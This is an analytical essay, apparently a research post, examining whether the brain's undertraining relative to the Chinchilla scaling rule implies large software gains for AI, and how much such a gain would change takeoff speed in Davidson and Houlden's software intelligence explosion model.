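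Children who lose half of the brain early in life can recover remarkably well, but their recovery is a weak test of whether a large brain reduces the data needed to learn. Even if each tenfold cut in size required 3.2 times more data, halving the brain would require only 1.4 times more, which would be hard to detect in a child's development.

### Distilling a large learner into a small one

One reply is that a machine can learn with a large network and then use a small one. Kim and colleagues trained an ensemble of eight models, with 2.4 billion parameters in total, and used it to generate text. They then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original training text, a process called distillation. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best ordinary model of its size. Gwern similarly suggests training a very large network and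 then removing most of its parameters.

Distillation reduces the compute needed to run the final model, but not the compute needed to produce it. The team still had to train all eight models, generate text with them and then train the student. If only a brain-sized network can learn efficiently from a lifetime of data, a developer has to train that network before distilling it. Distillation therefore doesn't provide the saving in training compute claimed in the undertraining argument.

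A related experiment by Kim and colleagues is stronger evidence against the double-counting objection. They used a 300-million-parameter model to train another of the same size. The student did much better than its teacher and matched the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Using more compute therefore helped as much as unlimited growth in the network would be expected to help. If this also works at the scale of the brain, a large network may be only one way to achieve the brain's sample efficiency.

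Developers can also keep the large network and give it more data. With 10²⁸ FLOP, a network with 10¹⁴ parameters could train on about 1.7 × 10¹³ data points, or 17,000 human lifetimes of 30 years. It would still have 120 times less data than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, compared with two million times less for the brain. If the scaling exponents are one third, it would need only about six times as much compute as a network with the recommended ratio and the same performance. A developer with enough useful data could therefore correct most of the undertraining and keep the full benefit of size. The result would be a model far more capable than a person, rather than a human-level model trained with less compute, so the double-counting objection applies mainly to estimates of how little compute could train a human-level AI.

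## Could AI developers obtain the gain through better software alone?

Current AI models can't gain from correcting a shortage of data, because they don't have one. Developers already train them on around 20 tokens per parameter, and often far more. By the Chinchilla rule, it is the brain that has too little data for its size, so developers could obtain the gain only after building something that learns like a brain.

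### Present models have the opposite imbalance

The table gives two ratios because many of the largest open models are sparse, and their training compute depends on the parameters active for each token. The figures come from Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter*, the *Synthetic pretraining tracker* (a public table of open models), and DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
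|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 480 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (2025) | 32 billion | 32 billion | 14 trillion | 440 | 440 |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | 32 billion | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 190 | 190 |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 710 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 110 | 2,500 |
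| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 670 |

The last column somewhat exaggerates the excess, because the best ratio of data to active parameters is probably several times higher for a sparse model than for a dense one. The upward trend is still clear. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022, and that by August 2025 recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates that leading models have up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio.

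Developers train smaller models on more data than is compute-optimal because smaller models are cheaper to run. One example is EXAONE 4.0, a dense model from the South Korean company LG. According to Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model with 102 billion parameters could reach the same error with 1.8 trillion training tokens and 2.4 times less training compute, but it would take 3.2 times as much compute to run. EXAONE's savings in running compute offset its extra training compute after it has processed about 11 trillion tokens, which is fewer than it was trained on.

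Correcting the balance between size and data in present models would therefore cut their training compute by a factor of about two, or five at 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, but would raise their running costs. AI models once had a mild form of the brain's problem, when developers followed the 2020 advice to favour size over data. Developers have already obtained the gain from fixing it, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) estimates was a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels.

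### Catching up with human learning comes first

Davidson and Houlden allow for this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* by estimating the room for improvement in two steps. They first count a gain of 4 OOMs from closing the gap between the 10²⁸ FLOP they assume for an automated AI researcher and the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime, and widen this to a range of 2 to 6. They then add 4 to 10 OOMs for going beyond the brain, including 1 to 5 from undertraining.

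In practice, the two gains might arrive together. A developer who discovered how brains learn would presumably choose the best balance of model size and training data for that method from the start, rather than build an undertrained copy of the brain first. Without that discovery, developers would have no brain-like system to rebalance.

The gap is also much larger in data than in compute. By the rule of 6 × N × D, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP, only 16 times the 6 × 10²³ estimated for the brain. The model was trained on 33,000 times as many tokens as the brain gets data points, counting one per second, but it has 2,000 times fewer active parameters than the brain has synapses.

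Patel (2026) writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that, counting only language, a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The difference persists after pretraining. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, but models currently attempt each training task hundreds or thousands of times. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and Patel estimates that self-driving cars need at least 1,000 times more data than the teenager, even counting the teenager's previous 16 years of experience.

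*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an online essay from June 2026, attributes much of the gap to unfair comparisons. People bring years of experience to a new task, while the network often starts with none. In one experiment it describes, researchers disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, keys or monsters. People then took over 20 minutes to complete the game, instead of under two. Most of the changes had little effect on a learning agent that had never relied on such knowledge.

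The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied that no known general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after 18 years of varied experience. That seems right, and it means there is something left to discover. But it doesn't show how much compute the discovery would save, which is what matters for a software intelligence explosion. According to the essay, most ways of closing the gap would take more compute than leading systems now use.

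### Does AI match a person at run time?

The 4-OOM estimate also assumes that Davidson and Houlden's automated researcher does as much useful work per FLOP as a human expert when running. If it needed 100 times more compute than a brain for the same work, comparing training compute alone would understate how far AI was behind. If it needed 100 times less, some of its training compute would have gone toward reducing the compute needed to run it, and the comparison would overstate the gap.

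Their scenario is at least consistent with this assumption. A cluster of chips that performs 10²⁸ FLOP in three months runs at about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. They picture 30,000 AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed, which is equivalent to 900,000 humans. If each human equivalent needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the researchers would use about 70% of the cluster.

An older model, OpenAI's o3, allows a rough comparison with the brain's computation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which o3 could use about 16 million tokens per task. o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. OpenAI hasn't published o3's size, but a model with 49 billion active parameters would need 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to process that many tokens. A brain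 running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would use 5.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour and a half.

The two are within a factor of four, so parity is a reasonable central guess, but the uncertainty is large. With Carlsmith's range for the brain, the model could be using anything from 30 times more compute than a person to 340 times less. The comparison also concerns short, self-contained software tasks, which suit AI better than most research does.

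### Where would the data come from?

A network with 10¹⁴ parameters needs 2 × 10¹⁵ training tokens to satisfy the Chinchilla rule, 60 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on. Training it on that many tokens takes 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The world's stock of public human-written text is around 300 trillion tokens by one widely cited estimate, about a seventh of what the network would need.

Compute is a tighter limit. According to Epoch AI, training Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest open models, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Closed laboratories rarely publish their training compute, but outside estimates for the largest runs of 2025 are around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training the brain-sized network would take over 2,000 times as much compute as those runs, and 120 times as much as training Davidson and Houlden's hypothetical automated researcher.

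Under the Chinchilla rule, developers with 10²⁸ FLOP would train a model of about 9 trillion parameters on 180 trillion tokens. That much text may exist, though a lot of it is low quality. If developers continued to use 20 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens per parameter to save on running costs, they would need about 800 trillion tokens for the same amount of compute, which is more than the estimated stock of text.

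A brain-like learner would need experience rather than text. The world's population lives through the 63 million years required at one data point per second in only three days, but hardly anyone records this experience, and most of it is repetitive. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers having 1,000 people in each job record their screens and surroundings, which would provide about 300 years of experience per job in four months. This would be ample for an AI that learned as efficiently as people do. Supplying 63 million years in the same time would take nearly 200 million people.

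Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to stop a software intelligence explosion. Better software, by definition, gets the same ability from less compute, and often from less data, so progress doesn't require ever more text. This is a good argument for improvements that reduce the need for data, but a weaker one for the undertraining gain, which comes from giving a learner more data relative to its size. Under the Chinchilla constants, matching the brain takes only seven times the brain's data, but using the gain to go far beyond the brain takes much more.

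### Making data uses compute

Developers can also use models to generate training data. Over 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens used to train Trinity Large, an American open model, were synthetic, meaning that other models wrote them. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes generating many examples of a model using tools to complete tasks. But the stock of chips is fixed in a software intelligence explosion, so compute used to generate data is unavailable for training.

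The rule for training compute gives a rough idea of the burden. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six. Suppose that a model of the same size writes all the data and the developer keeps a share q of it. Then:

compute to make the data ÷ compute to train on it = 1/(3q)

| Share of generated tokens kept | Compute for making data, relative to training | Share of the budget left for training |
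|---|---|---|
| All | 0.33× | 75% |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3× | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | 33× | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 330× | 0.3% |

Rewriting existing text takes little compute, because developers keep most of the output and can use a small model. For Nemotron 3 Nano, the chip company Nvidia used a model with 3 billion active parameters to rephrase web pages into about 2 trillion new tokens. By the same rule, this took 2 or 3% as much compute as training Nemotron 3 Nano.

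Hard problems are nearer the bottom of the table. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Patel calls this a kind of synthetic data, found by using a lot of compute. Failed attempts are informative too, so the table overstates the waste, but each attempt can be very long. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that the marginal information gained from the longest chains of reasoning is less than one bit per 10,000 tokens.

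The method also needs a model that sometimes solves the problem, because the model learns from its successful attempts. Patel describes a large industry of human experts who supply demonstrations and marking schemes to get models started. Forethought expects this source to run out once the data matches the best human work. Until then, developers can improve the data by filtering what exists or paying experts for more. After that, an AI must create better examples than any it has seen, which takes long reasoning and a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning already does this in some areas, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

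Improving the data can still save more compute than it uses. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, a blog post on the AI platform Hugging Face, cites improved text datasets that reduced the training needed by factors of 6 to 8. A developer who used 80% of its compute on data would have a fifth left for training, so a sevenfold improvement would give a net gain of 1.4-fold on the first model. Later models could reuse the data, which would increase the overall gain, provided that the data doesn't go out of date.

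### How fast has training efficiency improved?

Davidson and Houlden concede that the gains they expect would exceed anything on record. The largest example they cite is a 2-OOM fall, over three years, in the compute needed to match GPT-2. The first step, catching up with human learning, would require a gain of 4 OOMs. The table shows how long this step would take at the average rates that three studies have estimated, without any acceleration from automated research.

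| Study | Period | Gain per year | Years to gain 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 9 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 12 |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 20 |

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which inventions account for the highest of these estimates. They removed modern features from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Removing a feature less than doubled the compute in most cases. Adding their own results to published estimates for everything else, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold in small models, compared with 22,000-fold in the earlier study.

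Most of the missing gain appears only with more compute. The team compared transformers with LSTMs, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a modest level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level, which takes more compute. The team extrapolated this trend to the training runs of 2023 and found a 352-fold advantage, even for transformers scaled according to the 2020 advice. Including the Chinchilla correction and several smaller improvements brought the total to 3,360-fold. The team estimates that 88% of this total, measured in orders of magnitude, came from changes that become more valuable with scale.

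The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long. If the extrapolation is roughly right, much of what forecasters have measured as software progress depended on growing compute. Developers were finding better methods, but they were also getting more out of the transformer each year by making it larger. With a fixed stock of chips, that part of the gain would stop growing. Forethought accepts that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing.

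To measure the role of data, Patel and Han combined model designs and public text collections from different years, then trained small models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. On ten fairly easy tests, switching from 2019 to 2025 data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and the change in model design helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Beren Millidge argues similarly in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Most of the improvement that Patel and Han measured came from selecting better pages from the same web crawl, and there is a limit to how much of this developers can do. Patel and Han note that automated researchers might be good at this work, since they could test many selections quickly. They expect better selection to matter less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb poor text.

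The same two studies cast doubt on estimating a total by multiplying many separate gains. Gundlach's team measured a 7.9-fold gain from a combination of changes whose separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold. Patel and Han's yearly rate implies that better data and better models together gave about a 15-fold gain, though their separate gains multiply to 44-fold. In both cases, the combined gain was about a third of the product. Davidson and Houlden multiply seven possible gains. They lowered the top of their range from 14 OOMs to 10, partly because some of these gains might overlap. The gains from matching the brain and then shrinking it probably do.

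Progress has continued in 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot claims that training Kimi K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a model that roughly matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro while activating three to six times fewer parameters, and attributes this partly to better data selection. These are substantial improvements for a few months' work. But both teams changed their data as well as their methods, and neither result suggests that models now learn from nearly as little experience as humans do.

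### Research aimed at sample efficiency

Some researchers are now working on that problem directly. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, considers 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion but revealed little about its work. Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory launched in January 2026 with $180 million, was founded specifically to make AI that needs much less data.

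Patel doubts that the sample efficiency of training has improved much across the field in recent years, and Forethought says it is unclear whether it has. Forethought still expects AI to match human sample efficiency by the end of a software intelligence explosion. This might happen through a better training algorithm, synthetic data, an entirely new approach, or learning on the job without changing the model's parameters. Models already learn much faster from examples in their prompt than from training, although they can't yet build deep new skills this way.

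In the experiments with scarce text, a tenfold gain in data efficiency took tens of thousands of times more compute. Using that much compute makes sense for a developer who has run out of data, but it does not raise effective compute as Davidson and Houlden define it. A software intelligence explosion that relied on such methods would reach the limits of its fixed stock of chips sooner.

Byrnes is much more optimistic. He guesses that human-level AI will eventually run, and even train, on a single consumer graphics card. A card that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would complete about 10²³ FLOP in 30 years, 5 OOMs less than Davidson and Houlden's 10²⁸. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* accepts that better algorithms remain to be found, but predicts that they will need more compute. This disagreement about compute is probably the most important one for this part of the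 argument. The human brain learns from little data and, if Carlsmith's estimate is about right, with moderate compute, but nobody has shown that a learner on present chips can do both.

### Passing experts without learning as they do

AI systems achieved a lot in 2026 without matching human sample efficiency. They settled famous open problems in mathematics and outperformed experts on many other tasks. In November, METR reported that public models could complete about half of tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with an hour and a half for o3. These systems were trained on far more data than a person could take in over thousands of lifetimes.

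Inefficient training can be worthwhile because developers can copy the result. Patel gives the example of a person who had to read all the public code on the internet to become a competent programmer. Nobody would train such a person, but the same education can be worthwhile for an AI that is used billions of times. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, 10²⁸ FLOP of training supports 900,000 human equivalents. That is about 10²² FLOP each, or one-ninetieth of their estimate for one person's lifetime of learning.

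So a software intelligence explosion could begin while AI still learned much less efficiently than people, and Forethought expects it to begin that way. The achievements of 2026 make this more plausible. They are much weaker evidence that better software can make AI learn as efficiently as people, since they also depended on enormous amounts of data and compute. Many of them came in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and so generate almost unlimited practice.

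Today's models know transformers well because people have written millions of explanations and programs that use them. Forethought points out that a new learning method discovered by an AI would have no such literature, so the AI might understand its own invention less well than existing methods. It could write its own explanations and exercises, but would have to use compute to do so. Patel describes the leading laboratories' plan as automating AI research first, then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Those researchers would have to solve it without being sample-efficient themselves.

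## How much would the gain change the speed of takeoff?

If correcting undertraining would yield a gain and developers can obtain it, the gain speeds up takeoff mainly by giving software more room to improve. Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* can be used to estimate the speed of takeoff from that room for improvement, and it is simple enough to run by hand.

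### The model

The model starts on the day a company deploys ASARA, AI that can fully automate AI research. Davidson and Houlden define this as AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. The number of chips stays constant from then on. Software counts as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Since the AI does the research, each doubling of software also doubles the research labour.

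One line of the model determines whether progress speeds up:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r is the returns to software research, and p is how many times the pace of progress doubles when parallel research labour doubles. p is well below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and compete for the same chips. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

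A second line lowers r by the same amount after every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the effective limit. The distance to the limit appears nowhere else in the recurrence.

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Starting returns to software research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
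| Distance to the effective limit | 6 to 16 OOMs | 11 OOMs |

Davidson and Houlden assume that software was doubling every three months before ASARA, so with an initial speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes 11 days. At the median values of r and p, the second doubling is about 3% shorter.

### Where the starting values come from

The estimate of the initial speed-up draws on several rough methods. Five AI researchers, asked directly how much software progress would speed up, gave answers equivalent to tenfold on average. When asked about each source of speed-up separately, they gave answers equivalent to 28-fold. A simple economic formula gives 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of eightfold because weaker AI systems will probably have made some of the easy improvements before ASARA arrives.

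For r they began with an estimate by Epoch AI for computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. They then adjusted it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Methods applied after training bring further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
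| Researchers no longer get larger clusters to design for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software improves before ASARA | 1.2 |

The final value is close to the first only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. If any of the downward adjustments were slightly larger, r would fall below 1. The correction for larger clusters looks especially uncertain. Davidson and Houlden base it on OpenAI's estimate that efficiency at a fixed level of image recognition doubled every 16 months, compared with Epoch's estimate of 9 months. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the measured progress in language models came from changes that become more valuable with scale, this correction may be too small.

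### Seven ways to learn better than a brain

The distance to the limit has two parts. The first is the 2 to 6 OOMs needed to match human learning. The second comes from a list of seven ways in which AI could learn more efficiently than people do:

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data for the size of the network (undertraining) | 10 to 100,000× | 1 to 5 |
| A larger share of the data is relevant to the job | 3 to 10× | 0.5 to 1 |
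| Better data, such as expert teaching and superhuman examples | 3 to 300× | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100× | 0.5 to 2 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10× | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better basic learning algorithms | 3 to 30× | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10× | 0.5 to 1 |

The low estimates multiply to about 4 OOMs and the high estimates to about 14. Undertraining is the largest factor, contributing 1 of the 4 OOMs at the low end and 5 of the 14 at the high end. At the midpoint of every range, it contributes 3 of about 9 OOMs.

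The factor of 3 for relevance assumes that an expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on relevant study, while an AI could study around the clock. The factor of 3 to 10 for human variation is based on a guess that doubling the brain's computation adds about 30 IQ points, so 100 points would correspond to a tenfold increase in computation. The physical constraints include slow signals between distant parts of the brain and synapses that can respond only to local information.

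The model's range of 6 to 16 OOMs comes from lowering the top of the earlier range from 14 OOMs to 10, partly to allow for overlap, and then adding the gap between ASARA and human learning. In the model, each OOM counts as one year of AI progress, because effective compute had recently grown about tenfold a year.

### Three years of progress in one

The simulation repeatedly draws random values for the four inputs and runs the recurrence on each set. It draws the distance to the limit uniformly between 6 and 16 OOMs, and the other three inputs uniformly on a logarithmic scale.

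| Progress | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including the contribution of new chips. GPT-2 came out three years before the first ChatGPT, which came out three years before o3. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of past progress to software, so without better chips, six years' worth of software progress is needed to produce three years of overall progress.

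Two variants give similar results. In the first, developers use some of their gains to shorten training runs, so that retraining doesn't hold up faster progress. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one is then 57%, and the chance of fitting ten years into one is 19%. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before ASARA, while compute keeps growing. The chance of three years in one is 59%, and the chance of ten rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the rise to this variant's earlier start, when software is less advanced, which leads them to use higher values for r and the distance to the limit.

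Lukas Finnveden, commenting on the paper online, worked out which inputs matter for each result. With r fixed at 1, making three years of progress in one year requires an initial speed-up of 6, slightly below the median of 8. The effective limit is usually much more than three years of progress away, so it lowers the chance of this much progress in a year by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

The chance of making ten years of progress in one year depends much more on the limit. Finnveden found that removing the limit raised this chance to about 60%, roughly the chance that r starts above 1. Keeping the limit and setting r to 3.6 also gave about 60%, which is the chance that the limit is more than ten years of progress away. The chance that both conditions hold is about 36%. The published figure is half that because r starts falling immediately and progress slows well before the limit.

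Davidson agreed with this analysis and thought the model might still be too aggressive. Davidson wrote that even if r starts at 4 and the limit is 15 OOMs away, r could fall below 1 after a few OOMs rather than declining slowly all the way to the limit.

### Four doublings a year or eight?

Running the model at its medians requires converting a limit 11 years away into a number of doublings. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* says in a footnote that effective compute doubled four times a year, which gives 44 doublings. But in its results, three years of overall progress count as six years of software progress. Software doubles every three months, so those six years contain 24 doublings, or eight per year of overall progress. At that rate, 11 years contain 88 doublings.

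The published results fit only the second conversion. Ten years of progress take 80 doublings. At four doublings a year, even the most distant limit in the range would be only 64 doublings away, so no run could reach ten years, but 18% of the runs do. Davidson and Houlden may count each doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of software, which would reconcile the figures. The calculations below therefore use eight doublings a year.

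### Takeoff with and without the gain

The table keeps the other inputs at their medians and removes undertraining gains of different sizes from the limit.

| Undertraining gain removed | Distance to the limit | Time for 3 years of progress | Progress in the first year | Fastest pace, relative to before ASARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 years | 7.3 months | 4.4 years | 10.7× |
| 1 OOM | 10 years | 7.5 months | 4.3 years | 10.4× |
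| 3 OOMs | 8 years | 8.0 months | 3.9 years | 9.9× |
| 5 OOMs | 6 years | 9.3 months | 3.4 years | 9.4× |

The gain makes little difference to the speed of takeoff. Removing a gain of 3 OOMs, the midpoint of Davidson and Houlden's range, delays the first three years of progress by less than a month. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, so progress accelerates for only the first 1.8 OOMs even when the limit is 11 OOMs away. Most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump, which is unrelated to the brain.

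The conversion matters more at the shorter scale. With 44 doublings left before the limit, the first 24 take 10 months. With 12 fewer doublings left, they take 16.5 months. At four doublings a year, the gain would matter a good deal because the same progress would use up most of the available doublings.

The effect also depends strongly on r. The next table shows progress in the first year for different starting values:

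| Starting r | Limit 11 years away | Limit 8 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 1.2 | 4.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 2.5 | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |

At 2.5, software nearly reaches its limit within the year in both cases, so the limit determines how far it gets. The first three years' worth of progress takes a little over three months either way. Extra room therefore has the most effect on a takeoff that is already explosive, and it makes that takeoff larger rather than making it start faster.

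In the bottom row, the model's fastest doublings with the more distant limit take less than four hours, while training a leading model today takes months. This is a reason not to take the model too literally. The variant with retraining slows this acceleration, but the headline chances hardly change because they depend only on how much progress fits into a year or four months.

Removing the gain from undertraining would lower the chance of ten years of progress in one year, but how much depends on how we adjust for overlap between the remaining gains. Without undertraining, the listed gains beyond the brain add up to 3–9 OOMs. That is already below the cap of 10, so if the cap is the only adjustment, the total range falls only from 6–16 to 5–15 OOMs. If overlap instead removes the same share as before, the top of the total range falls to about 12. The chance that the limit is more than ten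 years of progress away falls from 60% to 50% in the first case and to about a third in the second. If the chance of ten years of progress in one year fell in proportion, it would go from 18% to roughly 15% or 10%.

### The limit also affects the starting r

The last adjustment in the estimate of r, from 1.7 to 1.2, assumes that software is currently about 10 OOMs from its limit. If r falls steadily to zero over that distance, it drops by 0.17 per OOM. Davidson and Houlden expect about 3 OOMs of progress before ASARA, so r drops by about 0.5.

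If the limit is only 7 OOMs away, r starts at 0.97 and falls by about 0.24 per OOM. With median estimates, progress then never accelerates. The first three years' worth of progress takes 14.8 months instead of 7.3, and the first year brings 2.7 years of progress instead of 4.4. If the whole range of r shifts down with its median, the chance that progress accelerates at all falls from 58% to 49%.

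This effect is much larger than the effect on room alone, but it depends on an inconsistency in the estimates. In the variant with a gradual speed-up, Davidson and Houlden put the limit about 14 OOMs away before the run-up to ASARA. At that distance, the same adjustment gives a starting r of 1.34, and removing 3 OOMs lowers it only to 1.24. So undertraining could affect whether progress accelerates, but only through a straight-line decline in r, which nobody has observed. Davidson and Houlden say their assumed rate of decline could be much too fast or much too slow. If r stays near its starting value until software is close to the limit, the distance to the limit has no effect on early acceleration.

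### When r starts below 1

With r at 0.7, each doubling takes at least 9% longer than the last, however far away the limit is. The first doubling takes 11 days, and by the end of the first year a doubling takes nearly two months. Software progress in that year is still about 3.6 times the usual amount because of the initial speed-up. Even with no limit, the year would bring only 1.9 years of overall progress, compared with 1.8 when the limit is 11 years away.

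In this case a brain with a large undertraining gain would show that software could eventually go very far, without implying a fast takeoff. Developers would get there slowly, helped by new chips. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how much automation would speed up progress without a software intelligence explosion, assuming that compute keeps growing exponentially. Using Davidson and Houlden's equations, with labour and compute equally important to research, software settles into a steady pace while it is far from its limit:

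doublings of software for each doubling of compute = r / (1 − r)

At 0.5, each doubling of compute brings one doubling of software, and at 0.7 it brings roughly 2.3 doublings. The undertraining gain doesn't appear in this formula and determines only how long the steady pace can last.

Growing compute would also help if r were above 1. In the online discussion, Davidson estimated that it would directly add about half a year of progress per year, and perhaps another half a year by speeding up software research.

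### Do the ranges mean anything?

The most persistent critic in the discussion objected that the model looks much more rigorous than its inputs are. Davidson and Houlden put the gain from better data at 3 to 300, for example, but the critic saw no reason it shouldn't be 3,000 or 3 million. The known physical limits on computation barely constrain such gains. Readers might therefore take the simulation as evidence about the size of an intelligence explosion, even though its result depends on guesses about that size.

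Davidson conceded much of this and added warnings to the paper, but maintained that it contains evidence. In particular, r may already be below 1, in which case the explosion would fizzle out early. Ten OOMs is also more than many technologies have gained in their history, so r would quite likely fall below 1 along the way. Davidson also pointed out that readers can see where some of the figures come from, such as the one for undertraining.

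That defence is fair for r, but weaker for undertraining. Showing the calculation makes the estimate easier to follow and criticise, but doesn't make its range more reliable. The result still depends on what counts as a data point and on whether brains obey anything like the Chinchilla law.

Finnveden thought the high end might be too low. The cost of a transistor fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, so very large gains do happen. Finnveden also noted that the historical gains Davidson and Houlden cite, such as the 2-OOM fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2, measure how much less compute a fixed ability needs. They are weaker evidence of how much more capable a model could become with the same compute, which is what the limit is meant to measure. Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument against a distant limit.

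Davidson then reran the simulation with up to 16 OOMs of room beyond the brain instead of 10. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years of progress in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%. Even a much larger undertraining gain would therefore mostly raise the odds of the most extreme outcomes.

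### Running out of compute for experiments

A distant limit is useful only if researchers can reach it, and AI research needs chips for experiments as well as ideas. The model combines labour L and experimental compute C in a standard economic formula:

research input = L^0.5 × C^0.5

With C fixed, a hundred times more labour still gives ten times more research input, and there is no ceiling. Economists describe this by saying that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1. If it is lower, each extra researcher eventually adds almost nothing without more chips. The general formula is:

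research input = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ), and L and C both start at 1. When ρ is negative, unlimited labour can raise research input only to 0.5^(1/ρ). Davidson and Houlden's equations make the pace of progress proportional to research input to the power of 0.6, which gives these ceilings:

| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible research input | Highest possible speed-up |
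|---|---|---|
| 1 (the model's assumption) | no ceiling | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 32× | 8× |
| 0.67 | 4× | 2.3× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 1.5× |

At an elasticity of 0.83, no number of AI researchers could achieve a speed-up greater than 8, the model's median. At 0.5, automation brings only a modest speed-up, and correcting undertraining would barely change it.

The evidence on this elasticity is inconclusive. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated it using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the baseline analysis, compute and labour were substitutes, so abundant AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In a second analysis, which allowed for the growing size of leading models, they were complements, so a shortage of chips would hold back progress. Which result applies depends on whether useful experiments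 can stay small or have to grow along with the best models.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one OOM of algorithmic progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* forecasts at least several OOMs. The two views are closer on acceleration than on total progress, because in the median case of the paper's model, progress accelerates for only 1.8 OOMs before it begins to slow.

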